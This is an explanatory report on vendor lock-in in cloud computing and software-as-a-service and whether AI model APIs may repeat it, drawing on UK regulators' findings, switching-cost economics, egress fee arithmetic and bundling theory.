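# Vendor lock-in through service complexity in cloud computing and software-as-a-service, and whether AI APIs will repeat it

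## What are vendor lock-in, cloud services and AI APIs?

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier despite a better deal from a rival because switching would cost too much. Companies that use cloud services, which means renting computing over the internet from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, have worried about lock-in for years. Many of them now also buy access to AI models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call on another, and people disagree about whether they will become just as locked in.

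The British Post Office wants to leave Fujitsu, the Japanese-owned company that supplies its branches with the Horizon till and accounting system under an agreement from 1999, but has not yet managed to. It has a strong motive, because faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing from branches, and more than 900 of the sub-postmasters who ran them were wrongly prosecuted. Yet in November 2025 the Post Office agreed to pay Fujitsu another £41 million to keep Horizon until March 2027. In the same week a spokesperson said that it was "committed to moving away from Fujitsu", according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*.

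The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a public procurement notice, gives its reasons for staying with Fujitsu. Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, all written in outdated programming languages. No product on the market would do the whole job without heavy customisation. While a new contractor learned the system, the Post Office would have to pay to run two services at once, on top of the costs of exit and transition. It had already tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's. According to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*, it gave up in late 2022 because the move was too difficult and expensive, after spending £31 million, and contract extensions with Fujitsu to April 2025 cost £95.6 million.

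The notice may overstate how hard leaving would be, because the Post Office extended the contract without a competition, under a rule that requires it to show that changing contractor is impractical. The notice also doesn't estimate the cost of leaving. The £31 million is better evidence, since it was actually spent on a move that failed. Leaving is still possible. OneView Commerce (2026), a retail software company, announced in August that it had won the contract for the Post Office's new till system, 27 years after the Fujitsu agreement began.

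### Switching costs, multi-homing and service complexity

A switching cost is the money and labour a customer must spend, and the risk it must take, to replace one supplier with another. Fees are often the smaller part. *Customer views on egress fees*, an appendix to the 2025 cloud market decision by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports customers' opinions of the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud. One customer told the CMA that these fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main cost of switching was time and effort. Others, with a great deal of stored data, called the fees a significant obstacle.

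If moving costs S and the customer expects to stay with the new supplier for T years, moving is worthwhile only if the rival's offer is better by more than S/T a year. An engineer at a British leisure company guessed that changing cloud would be "a good seven figure project", in one of the 60 interviews for *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024), which the research firm Jigsaw prepared for the CMA. If the move cost £1 million and the company planned five years ahead, a rival would have to be more than £200,000 a year cheaper, so a saving of £150,000 a year would not be enough. But the engineer was also content with his current provider and its prices. A contented customer isn't locked in by the definition above, but contented and locked-in customers both stay with their provider, which makes lock-in hard to measure.

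Lock-in is also a matter of degree, and it is sometimes sensible to accept. In *Don't get locked up into avoiding lock-in*, Hohpe (2019) gives the example of a company that could replace its database for $50,000 and has perhaps a 5% chance of ever wanting to. Making the exit free would save it $2,500 on average, but the engineering would probably cost far more. Hohpe, a software architect who used to work at Google Cloud, also distinguishes dependence on a vendor from dependence on a product, on staff skills and on legal requirements. Open-source software can reduce dependence on the vendor while leaving the other kinds in place.

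Multi-homing, which cloud customers usually call "multi-cloud", means using several suppliers of the same kind of service at once. It can help in price negotiations, since part of the customer's work already runs elsewhere, but it has its own costs. One retailer in Jigsaw's interviews kept 60 to 70 terabytes of data with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and wanted to keep its backups with another company. That would have meant paying to send the data out every month, so the retailer settled for Amazon's own backup service, which it considered adequate but short of features.

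Service complexity is the number of interlocking proprietary features (those a single seller controls) that a customer depends on, and how hard they are to compare or replace. Horizon, which combined five systems in one, is an extreme case. A more ordinary one is the transport company whose monthly AWS invoice ran to over 100 pages and needed full-time attention in its finance team. When a bill is that hard to read, the customer will also have trouble working out what a rival would charge for the same thing.

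### How companies sell cloud computing

Cloud providers sell in layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure as a service, which means rented processing power, storage and networking. The next layer is managed services, ready-made components such as a database or a message queue (which passes messages between programs). The provider runs them, and customers reach them through the provider's own interface. Most platform as a service is of this kind. The top layer is software-as-a-service (SaaS), finished software, such as an office suite, that its seller runs and rents out by subscription. Customers of the lower two layers typically get a monthly bill for what they used. They can pay less under a committed-spend agreement, in which they promise to spend or use a minimum amount over a year or more. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on the lower two layers in 2024, according to the CMA's *Cloud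 services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025). Lock-in differs considerably between layers. One rented machine is much like another, but Jigsaw's interviewees mostly found managed services and databases the hard part to move, because engineers have to rewrite code for a different provider's interface.

### How companies sell access to AI models

An AI API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs, and the customer pays for use. An online shop's software might send a shopper's complaint with some instructions and get back a draft reply. The shop doesn't train a model or own special hardware.

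*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of company that can be involved in producing that reply. Three of the four economists who wrote it work at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell in this market. Creators, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models. Inference providers run the trained models on large clusters of computers to answer requests, a process called inference. Aggregators offer many companies' models through one interface. A company can have more than one of these roles. Google, for example, trains and runs its own models and also sells Anthropic's through its cloud.

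How much choice a customer has depends on whether the creator publishes the model. The creator of an open-weight model releases the trained parameters, so any company can run the model and sell access. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and more than 20 of them might offer the same open-weight model. A customer can therefore switch providers and keep the same model. The creator of a closed model decides who may run it. For example, Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can switch between these sellers too, but to leave the creator of a closed model they have to get used to a different model.

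Sellers bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and quote prices per million tokens. They usually charge less for the tokens a customer sends than for those the model generates, and much less for text the provider has stored from an earlier request. At invented but ordinary-looking prices of $3 per million tokens sent, $15 per million generated and $0.30 per million re-read from storage, a request with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and a 1,000-token reply costs 4.5 cents. If 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens were already in storage, it costs about 2.3 cents. Some models also generate "reasoning" tokens for intermediate steps, which add to the bill. The price list is short compared with a hundred-page cloud invoice, but the bill for a given task depends on how many tokens the model needs to do it.

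The leading aggregator is OpenRouter. A developer writes code for OpenRouter's interface and can then choose among hundreds of models, or let OpenRouter pick whichever provider of a given model is cheapest or fastest. OpenRouter charges 5.5% on the credits that customers buy. In *Dependency only becomes lock-in when you cannot switch*, a consultant's blog post, Vonk (2026) argues that a company whose software calls a model directly from forty places needs major rework to switch, while a company that routes those calls through one gateway only changes a setting. That is true of the connection, but the company must still check that the new model does the job as well. The gateway is also a supplier itself, and others seem to think its position is valuable. Vonk relays reports from August 2026 that the payments company Stripe was buying OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, about five times its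 valuation three months earlier.

### The sequence behind the worry

People who expect AI APIs to lock in customers as cloud services did are assuming four conditions.

1. Sellers compete hard for new customers, with low prices, free credits or help with moving.
2. Customers' systems come to depend on one seller, and switching costs grow.
3. Rivalry thins. Sellers drop out or merge, or the ones that remain stop bidding for each other's customers.
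4. Prices for existing customers rise, or stop following costs down. This is harvesting: charging existing customers more because leaving would cost them more than staying.

Lock-in can lead to higher prices because a seller whose customers can't easily leave has less reason to match its rivals' prices. But each condition is a separate claim that can be checked on its own.

Intense competition for new customers is the easiest to see, because sellers advertise it. One IT company told Jigsaw that, after two years with Amazon, it had moved to Google for lower costs and £300,000 of free credits over two years. So the offers that attract customers can also help them leave, as long as a rival is willing to pay for the move.

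Dependence is best measured in work. An e-commerce company in the same interviews expected its change of cloud to take a month and needed about three. Counting the customers who leave is more tempting and less informative. Fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers change provider each year, the CMA found, and that looks like lock-in until one reads that many of Jigsaw's interviewees could see no good reason to move. (Both things can be true. People who assume that a move would be painful don't spend much time looking for reasons to make one.)

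The evidence on whether competition is weakening comes from market shares, the entry of new sellers and profits. In 2024, Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of the market for renting out machines across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had between 5% and 10%. Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns in this market well above their cost of capital, which is the return investors require for the risk.

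Prices are harder to check than they look because of the clause about costs. Suppose a service costs its seller 60 to provide and sells for 100. Some years later, it costs 20 to provide and sells for 80. Customers have had a price cut, but the seller's margin has risen from 40 to 60. Detecting this requires figures on cost as well as price, and sellers rarely publish what a service costs them.

The cloud market does not fit these conditions neatly. *Cloud services market study final report*, published in 2023 by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warned that barriers to switching would affect more customers as the market matured. Two years later the CMA concluded that such barriers did lock customers into their first choice of provider and that the market was highly concentrated. Yet it also found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years while others had fallen. It still thought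 that more competition would bring better prices, but the price record alone did not show this. For AI, falling token prices are likewise weak evidence against lock-in, because the first condition also predicts low prices while sellers are still trying to win customers.

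## How can switching costs lead to higher prices?

A seller that can charge locked-in customers more also has a reason to charge new customers less, since each one it wins will find it hard to leave later. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes the seller's choice between a low price that captures market share and a high price that profits from existing customers. In the basic model, which Klemperer published in 1987, switching costs always raise the later price. Whether they make customers worse off overall depends on how much of the later gain the seller passes on to them as an early discount.

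### The two-period model

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) describe the simplest case in their research survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*. Two sellers offer the same product to one customer, who will buy it twice. At the first purchase, neither seller can commit to a price for the second. Suppose each unit costs either seller 10 to supply, and switching sellers between purchases would cost the customer 4.

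At the second purchase, the rival will not charge less than its cost of 10, because there is no third purchase on which to recover a loss. Buying from the rival would cost the customer 10 plus 4 for the switch, so the current seller can keep the customer by charging just under 14, for a profit of about 4. Both sellers expect this profit when they compete for the first purchase. If one of them asks 8, it loses 2 now and gains 4 later, so the other can undercut it and still come out ahead. The price therefore falls to 6, where the loss on the first sale equals the profit on the second.

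The customer pays 6 and then 14, an average of 10, which is also the price without a switching cost. In general, if a unit costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the switching cost is s, the prices are c₁ − s and c₂ + s, so s cancels out of the total. This holds even if the customer doesn't anticipate the later price, because the sellers do and lower the first price accordingly.

This pattern is still somewhat inefficient if the customer can vary how much it buys. At a price of 6, the customer will buy units that are worth only 8 to it but cost 10 to supply. At a price of 14, it won't buy units that are worth 12 to it, even though they also cost 10 to supply.

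The larger risk is that the early discount shrinks. If only one seller is bidding seriously for new customers, or both have stopped trying to undercut each other, nothing pushes the first price down to 6. The later price is still 14, because it depends on the switching cost and the rival's cost.

| What happens at the first purchase | First price | Later price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers bid away the whole later profit | 6 | 14 | 10 |
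| Sellers bid away half of it | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Sellers offer no discount | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| A contract fixes both prices in advance | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An introductory discount can shrink even when competition is strong. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a very low introductory price may attract customers who leave as soon as it ends, and that sellers may spend the expected profit on advertising instead of on lower prices. Sellers also have difficulty charging less than zero. If the product costs 2 to supply and switching costs the customer 4, the model's first price is minus 2, but paying people to try a product attracts people who want only the money.

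### Does competition for the first sale protect buyers?

Kodak once used much the same reasoning as a legal defence. It made copiers and microfilm equipment, and when independent firms began to service these machines, it restricted their supply of parts. The firms sued, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992). The case concerned an aftermarket, meaning the market for what owners of a product need later, such as repairs and spare parts.

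Kodak said that it had no market power in equipment, so if it overcharged for service, buyers would choose other machines. *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak* (2012), a review by the law firm Arnold & Porter, recounts Kodak's argument that the repair firms' theory "simply makes no economic sense". The Court refused to turn Kodak's argument into a general rule and wanted judges to look at the facts of each market. Replacing a machine may be expensive, and buyers may struggle to work out in advance what years of service will cost. The Court ruled only that the repair firms might be able to prove that Kodak had exploited customers. Lower courts then read the decision narrowly, and *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, described the doctrine as slowly dying.

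Economists disagreed about whether makers would overcharge. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a maker with a reputation to protect was unlikely to exploit the owners of its machines. Severin Borenstein and colleagues found that makers do tend to set high prices in aftermarkets they control. But according to *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?* (2016), both sides largely agreed that if the equipment market is competitive, makers have to give the extra profit back through cheaper equipment. The first row of the table shows this case, with a price of 14 for service and 6 for the machine.

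That agreement assumes that the discount reaches buyers in full, so it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Reputation also protects owners only while the maker still wants new buyers. In a later model by Borenstein and colleagues, which Farrell and Klemperer describe, a high service price brings in money from existing owners but puts off new ones, so the maker sets that price between cost and the monopoly price. A maker that is winding down a product has few new buyers to lose, so it has less reason to keep the service price low.

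Carlton and Waldman nevertheless concluded in *Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets* that courts should hesitate before intervening in aftermarkets. They showed that conduct that reduces competition for parts or repairs can be an efficient way to solve other problems in those markets. Whatever courts do, a buyer comparing two offers still needs to know what the follow-on purchases will cost.

### How large can the premium be?

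The customer's break-even figure, the switching cost divided by the time it expects to stay with the new supplier, also tells the current seller how much more than a rival it can charge. If a move costs $1.2 million once and the customer plans 36 months ahead, the limit is $1.2 million / 36, or about $33,300 a month above a rival's equal offer. (The division ignores interest. If the customer values money a month away at 1% less, the limit is nearer $39,500.)

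The planning horizon matters as much as the cost of the move. If the customer has only 12 months to recover the same $1.2 million, the limit is $100,000 a month. A customer about to retire a system is in a weak position because a stopgap will not be in use long enough to pay for itself. The Post Office, which is extending Horizon a year at a time while it prepares a replacement, is in roughly this position.

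The limit applies to the gap between the two prices, not to the price itself. If the rival's offer falls from $100,000 a month to $60,000, the current seller has to cut its price from about $133,300 to about $93,300. The customer then pays 30% less, but still pays a premium of about $33,300 a month over the rival's offer.

A rival may well look further ahead than the customer does. It could offer to pay the full $1.2 million, expecting to become the hard-to-leave supplier itself. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) shows how this limits the premium when the products are identical. Let β be the value to the rival today of a dollar it will receive next month, say 99 cents. A premium of v a month, collected indefinitely, is then worth v / (1 − β), or 100v. Paying for the move is profitable if 100v is more than $1.2 million, so the current seller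 has to keep its premium at or below $12,000 a month. The general limit is (1 − β) × S, where S is the switching cost, which amounts to a month's interest on S.

Farrell and Klemperer get a similar result for a market that new sellers can enter freely and where customers come and go. If the cost is still 10, the switching cost is still 4, and the chance of a customer buying again, adjusted for interest, is 0.9, new customers pay 6.40 and existing ones pay 10.40. The gap is still 4, but existing customers now pay only 0.40 more than cost. They paid 14 in the two-period model because rivals had no future sales to finance a bid for them. So a locked-in customer's bill depends heavily on whether other sellers are still willing to cover its switching cost, as Google did in part when it offered the IT company £300,000 of free credits.

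### The case that switching costs lower prices

Until the 2000s, most theorists thought switching costs raised prices on balance. Beggs and Klemperer, in *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, extended the model to infinitely many periods in which new customers arrive and some old ones leave, and found higher prices and profits than in a market without switching costs. But they assumed that customers never switch sellers once attached to one.

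Dubé and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model the two products differ, customers' tastes shift from one purchase to the next, and customers sometimes switch despite the cost. The equations have no simple solution, so they have to be solved by computer. With one set of values, in arbitrary units, the average price paid is 1.81 when switching is free. It falls to 1.44 when the switching cost is 2, rises back above 1.81 only when the cost reaches about 4, and is 2.18 when the cost is 5. Prices fell and then rose in the same way with every set of values they tried.

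The fall comes from the value of future loyalty. The rival cuts its price to lure the customer away, and the current seller, expecting this, holds its own price down. When Dubé and colleagues made the sellers short-sighted, so that they ignored future profits, the average price in the same model rose with every increase in the switching cost. When they made the products more alike, the climb began at a lower switching cost. (With identical products there is no dip at all, since competition has already brought the price down to cost.)

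*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* tested which side of the dip real markets are on. It used purchase records from 2,100 households in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995, and looked at those that regularly bought refrigerated orange juice or margarine. Frequent special offers helped to separate habit from taste. If a household tried a second-choice brand because it was on offer and kept buying it after the price went back up, habit was the more likely reason. The average switching cost was 19% of the price for orange juice and 13% for margarine. Simulated prices were lower with these costs than without them, by as much as 18% in the version published as a journal article in 2009.

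It is doubtful how far this result carries over to business computing, where changing vendors can mean rewriting software. The 2006 draft suggests that the result holds for switching costs of up to four times the purchase price. But that figure comes from multiplying the estimated switching costs by four, and four times 19% is only about three-quarters of the price. In the version of the model that fitted the data better, orange juice prices were already above the no-switching-cost level when the estimates were tripled. The journal article claims only that prices don't rise even when switching costs are about as large as the price.

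Cabral (2009), in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, explained why small switching costs in particular should lower prices. A small switching cost lets the current seller raise its price a little and forces the challenger to lower its own by about the same amount. If each is equally likely to make the sale, these changes cancel out. Both sellers also lower their prices to win a customer who will be worth more later, so the net effect is lower prices. The changes don't cancel out when the switching cost is large, or when the current seller is much more likely to make the sale, for instance because its product is better.

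### What decides between the two effects

Growth in new customers matters most when a seller has to charge everyone the same price. Using the same numbers as before, suppose that rivals charge 10, that the seller has 100 existing customers who will buy once more and then leave, and that new customers will buy twice. If the seller charges 14, it earns 400 from the existing customers and wins no new ones. If it charges 9, it loses 1 on every sale but wins all the new customers, who will pay 14 next time. With 200 new customers, it loses 300 now and makes 800 later, a net gain of 500, which is more than it would earn by charging 14. With 100 new customers, the net gain is only 200, so charging 14 is better. Existing customers in a growing market therefore get low prices meant to attract new customers, and their prices rise when growth slows.

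That protection disappears if the seller can tell old and new customers apart, because it can then charge each group its own price, as in the two-period model. Cloud providers can do this with free credits for new customers and privately negotiated contracts for existing ones. But separate prices also make it cheaper to win customers from a rival. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* notes that sellers can then compete fiercely for customers who are not loyal to them without giving up profit on those who are. With a single published price, a seller that cuts its price to attract a rival's customers has to give its own customers the same cut.

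Economists disagree about how buyers' foresight changes the effect of switching costs on prices. If buyers expect a price cut to last, switching costs make them respond more to it, because they will benefit from it for a long time. If they expect it to be temporary, they respond less. Fully rational buyers should respond even less, because a seller that gains many customers today will have more reason to raise its price tomorrow. Farrell and Klemperer thought the last two cases more realistic and concluded that switching costs usually raise prices. Rhodes (2013) also assumed forward-looking buyers, but found that switching costs could raise or lower prices in the long run and were more likely to raise them in the short run. In the journal version, *Re-examining the effects of switching costs*, he argued that they make markets more competitive in the long run unless buyers are much more patient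 than sellers, because sellers gain far more by locking buyers in than buyers gain by avoiding it.

Prices also depend on how patient sellers are. A company that needs cash this year will care less about customers it might keep for ten years. Farrell and Klemperer expect the balance between harvesting and investing to shift with interest rates and the business cycle.

In theory, a contract that fixes future prices removes the problem, as in the last row of the table. Sellers then compete over the whole life of the purchase, and the cheapest supplier wins. But real contracts last only a few years, and the switching cost is still there at renewal, probably larger. They also rarely specify quality, so a seller that can't raise its price can cut back on support or improvements instead. Some contracts even add switching costs. With a rebate for staying, as with an airline's frequent-flyer scheme,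 customers give up money if they leave, even though the rebate creates no extra engineering work.

### A test with telephone numbers

According to Cabral (2012), most studies suggest that switching costs raise prices, though some find the opposite. Clean tests are scarce because switching costs rarely change on a known date while everything else stays the same. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found a case close to this in American toll-free telephone numbers.

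Before 1 May 1993, the digits after 800 in a toll-free number identified the telephone company, so a business that switched companies had to change its number and every advertisement and business card that carried it. From that date, businesses could keep their numbers when they switched. Regulators required telephone companies to offer similar customers the same price, whether they were new or existing. The market was also growing fast, and toll-free minutes rose almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999. By the reasoning above, switching costs might well have been keeping prices low under these conditions, and removing them could have raised prices.

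Prices fell when customers became able to keep their toll-free numbers after changing carriers. Viard studied 219 AT&T contracts for large businesses from 1990 to 1994 and compared those with toll-free service to those without. He could also account for AT&T's costs, because regulators set most of the fees it paid to local telephone companies. Prices for contracts with toll-free service fell by 7.8%, with 3.4 points of the drop coming after the authorities decided on the change in 1991 and 4.4 points after it took effect. Prices for the other contracts did not change significantly. Toll-free calls made up only about a third of a typical contract, so Viard estimated that toll-free prices themselves fell by about 14%. Margins fell further on larger contracts, whose customers presumably had the most to lose by changing numbers. MCI, a smaller company, also cut its toll-free prices.

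Part of the fall in prices may reflect one-time bargaining, because regulators also let customers cancel existing contracts when the change came in, and AT&T renegotiated many of them in advance. But the right to cancel worked by making it easier to leave, as the change itself did.

Viard's result is consistent with that of Dubé and colleagues if toll-free customers' switching costs started out past the dip, where they were high enough to raise prices. Shin and Sudhir made this argument in 2009, although they mistook the toll-free market for mobile telephones and based it on mobile customers' long contracts. The argument applies about as well to AT&T's business customers, whose contracts averaged 3.7 years. A 2021 study of the beer market by He and Siebert found the same fall and rise in prices.

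AT&T's dominance probably mattered too. Its share of the toll-free market was 80% in early 1990 and still 67% at the end of 1994. In the model in Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, a dominant seller charges more than its smaller rival and slowly loses share to it. Higher switching costs slow this loss and, if the sellers are unequal enough, raise current prices. Once the sellers are closer in size, switching costs make them compete harder. Fabra and Garcia concluded that switching costs should worry regulators only in concentrated markets.

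## How do complex, bundled services make a customer hard to move?

Economic models represent the switching cost as a single number. For a cloud customer, that cost grows over years, mostly through sensible decisions. Each time the customer's engineers use a ready-made service instead of writing their own, they finish sooner, but they also add something the company will have to replace if it leaves.

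### Moving one application

Suppose an online shop runs its order system on AWS. When a shopper pays, a short program writes the order to a database, DynamoDB, and puts a message in a queue, SQS. A second program picks up the message, emails a receipt and sends the order to the warehouse. Amazon runs both the database and the queue. The programs are serverless functions on Lambda, so Amazon starts them in response to events and the shop never manages a machine. Amazon's identity system, IAM, controls what each program may read or change.

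Suppose the shop wants to move to machines rented from another company. *The Architecture You Did Not Design*, a blog post by Voss that is critical of AWS, lists open-source replacements for each part.

| Part | Possible replacement | What engineers rewrite | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database (DynamoDB) | Cassandra, ScyllaDB or MongoDB | The layout of the data and every query | No orders lost or changed; speed on a busy day |
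| Queue (SQS) | Kafka or NATS | Code that sends, receives and confirms messages | No order skipped or sent twice |
| Functions (Lambda) | Containers (packaged programs) on rented machines | Whatever starts the programs and adds copies at busy times | A sudden rush of orders |
| Identity (IAM) | Keycloak for sign-in, Open Policy Agent for permissions | Every permission rule | Each program can reach what it needs and nothing else |
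| Monitoring (CloudWatch) | Prometheus and Grafana | Dashboards and alarms | Alarms go off when they should |

The shop's own rules, such as how it calculates postage, survive almost unchanged. The work is in everything that uses Amazon's interfaces, and much of it involves behaviour that is easy to overlook. Databases differ, for example, in whether a program that reads a record just after another program has changed it gets the updated version. With the wrong setting, a shopper could pay and then find an empty order page. Message queues differ too. SQS hides a message while one program works on it and deletes it when the program confirms success. Kafka keeps messages in an ordered log, and each program records how far it has read. An order that the program can't process may therefore hold up the orders behind it, unless the engineers write code to set it aside. A small test is unlikely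 to reveal either problem.

Voss thinks the permission rules are the most expensive part to move. Companies add to them for years, rarely document them anywhere else, and write them in a language and naming system specific to AWS. New rules that are too strict stop the application from working, while rules that are too loose expose customers' data without breaking anything. Amazon's key service doesn't let customers export the keys it creates, so the shop also has to decrypt its data on the way out and encrypt it again with new keys.

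Orders keep arriving during the move. The engineers have to copy the old records, send new orders to both systems, compare the results, and keep the old system ready in case the new one fails. For a while the shop pays for both systems, as the Post Office expected to do with Horizon.

Voss estimates that moving 50 applications costs about €1.2 million, or €24,000 each, and takes 8 to 12 months. The post attributes these figures to industry averages without naming a source, so they are a rough guide at best. The first application also costs more to move than later ones, because a company has to rebuild its sign-in system and retrain its engineers beforehand. This makes it expensive to try out a new provider with just one application.

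Some companies do leave. Voss cites 37signals, the maker of the project-management software Basecamp. The company spent about $3.2 million on AWS in 2022, bought its own equipment for roughly $2.2 million, and by 2024 was spending less than $1 million a year.

Finished business software creates similar dependence through customisation. The customer has no code to rewrite, but it has usually adapted the product with its own approval steps, reports and links to other programs. It can often export its records but not these adaptations. Hohpe counts heavy customisation as a form of lock-in, and notes that skilled staff are especially scarce for products that have their own programming language or that use only settings and no programming. Switching products also means retraining everyone who uses the software, not just a team of engineers.

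### What it costs to take the data out

Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in for free and charge an egress fee when it leaves. Microsoft Azure charges by the gigabyte, at rates that fall as the month's total rises, according to its current price list, *Bandwidth pricing*. Sending 100 terabytes (100,000 gigabytes) from North America or Europe to the internet in one month costs $7,683.

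| Portion of the transfer | Price per GB | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 GB | Free | $0 |
| Next 10,000 GB | $0.087 | $870 |
| Next 40,000 GB | $0.083 | $3,320 |
| Last 49,900 GB | $0.07 | $3,493 |

Azure charges $6,394 if the data travels over other companies' networks instead of Microsoft's. Azure's default price is very close to those of its main rivals. The same transfer to a North American destination costs about $7,770 at the rates in Google Cloud's *All networking pricing*, and about $7,800 at the AWS rates listed by CloudZero, which sells cloud cost-tracking software. According to Ofcom, some smaller providers charge a fifth to a tenth as much. Ofcom thought the big providers' fees were probably higher than necessary to recover costs.

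The $7,683 is less than 1% of Voss's €1.2 million in engineering work, and a customer who leaves for good may not have to pay it. Azure refunds egress fees to departing customers, and AWS waives them for eligible customers who move all their data off AWS or off one of its services, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. From January 2027, EU law will ban all switching charges.

The fee matters more to a customer who wants to stay and also use a rival. Suppose a company keeps its sales data on Azure but prefers another provider's analysis tools, which need 100 terabytes of that data a month. Sending it costs about $92,000 a year. If the company uses Microsoft's tools in the same data centre instead, the transfer is free. It would therefore choose the rival's tools only if they were at least $92,000 a year better or cheaper. A slow migration has the same problem, because the systems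 that have moved keep exchanging data with those that haven't.

Transfer fees can be high for customers with very large stores of data. 37signals had to find storage for 18 petabytes, or 18 million gigabytes. At 5 cents a gigabyte, the rate CloudZero gives for AWS's largest transfers, sending out that much data would cost $900,000 without a waiver or a negotiated price.

### Discounts, licences and bundles

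Some contracts discourage customers from moving part of their work, even when that part would be easy to move. A committed-spend agreement can do this because the percentage discount typically rises with the amount promised. Suppose a company buys services with a list price of $10 million a year at a 10% discount, so it pays $9 million. If it moved work with a list price of $2 million to a rival, its discount would fall to 6% and its bill would fall by $1.48 million to $7.52 million. The company would save money only if the rival charged less than $1.48 million, which is 26% below the current provider's list price, even though the current discount is only 10%.

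A rival that bids for all the work only has to beat $9 million, but the customer then has to do the engineering needed to move everything. Ofcom was concerned about discounts of this kind, but the CMA later decided that rivals could profitably compete against them.

Licence terms can also make a customer hard to move. The CMA found that Microsoft doesn't license some of its products to AWS and Google, and that customers who already have licences for those products mostly can't use them on their clouds. A customer who depends on one of these products may have to replace it to move to AWS or Google.

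Bundling means selling several products together at a price that makes it unattractive to buy one of them elsewhere. Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, showed that a company with market power in two products can use a bundle to keep out a rival that has only one of them. For example, suppose that 1,000 customers could use a word processor and a spreadsheet. Each customer values each program at anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely and the two values independent, and extra copies cost nothing to make. A company that sells the programs separately earns the most by charging $50 for each, which brings in $25,000 per program. A rival with an equally good spreadsheet could charge $49 and take almost all of the spreadsheet revenue.

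Now the company sells the two programs only as a pair, for $100. Half the customers buy, so it still earns $50,000 if it has no rival. But anyone who wants the word processor now gets a spreadsheet with it, which leaves the rival with customers who don't much want the word processor. The rival's best price is about $33, and it earns only about $14,800. If entering the market costs $20,000, the rival would enter against the separate products but not against the bundle, so the company keeps it out without cutting prices. If the rival enters anyway, the company still earns about $27,800, more than the $25,000 it would keep by selling the word processor on its own.

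Nalebuff found that bundling benefits a monopolist much more by deterring entry than by helping it charge different customers different amounts, which was the older explanation for the practice. The earlier *Competing Against Bundles* (2000) showed that the advantage grows with the number of products, and offered this as one reason Microsoft Office overtook established rivals to each of its programs. A customer who has already paid for the suite usually saves nothing by dropping one program, so switching to a rival's version has to be worth that version's full price.

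Not every bundle makes customers hard to move. According to an older argument associated with the University of Chicago, bundling is seldom a profitable way to harm competition, so a bundle is more likely to exist because it is efficient. De Cornière describes an exception, in which a seller supplies inputs to competing businesses and makes a secret contract with each. Bundling can then be profitable and harm competition even if no rival leaves the market. Privately negotiated cloud contracts somewhat resemble this arrangement.

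### Prices that are hard to compare

A customer considering a move also has to work out what the rival would charge, and even the units differ. Azure charges by the gigabyte and Google Cloud by the gibibyte, which is 7% larger, so Google's price of 8 cents per gibibyte is about 7.5 cents per gigabyte. Google's price list for networking alone runs to about 118,000 characters.

Customers can also pay more than one charge to move the same data. AWS machines on a private network often reach the internet through a NAT gateway, for which AWS charges 4.5 cents an hour plus 4.5 cents per gigabyte, according to AWS's *Amazon VPC*. On 100 terabytes, the per-gigabyte charge adds $4,500 to the egress fee of about $7,800, so a buyer who compared only egress fees would miss more than a third of the bill.

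Some of this detail reflects real differences in cost, but sellers can also gain from making prices hard to compare. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) examines Pricewatch, a website that ranked computer-parts shops by price. Some shops listed a memory module for $1 and charged $40 for shipping. Pricewatch responded by capping the basic shipping fee at $11. Shops also advertised a poor-quality module, sometimes with no warranty, and used their own websites to persuade visitors to buy a better one.

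Their data came from a company with two such shops and covered about a year from May 2000. For its cheapest modules, a 1% price rise cut sales by roughly 17% to 33%, depending on the type of module. Sales this sensitive to price would normally limit the markup to between 3% and 6%, but the company's average was about 12%, partly because buyers didn't check every price and partly because cutting the advertised price attracted the least profitable customers. For one size of module, the poor-quality version made up 63% of sales when a shop was first on Pricewatch's list, and 35% when it was tenth.

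A competitor may not win customers by explaining all this to them. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* shows why, using the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. One hotel advertises the room for $80 and makes up the difference with $20 of extras, such as parking and telephone calls, which guests don't consider when they book. A competitor charges $100 with no extras and warns guests about the first hotel. Guests who understand the warning still book the $80 room, but they avoid the extras. Doing so is an inconvenience worth about $10 to them, so their stay costs the equivalent of $90, which is still less than the competitor's price. The warning therefore helps the first hotel's guests without winning the competitor any of them.

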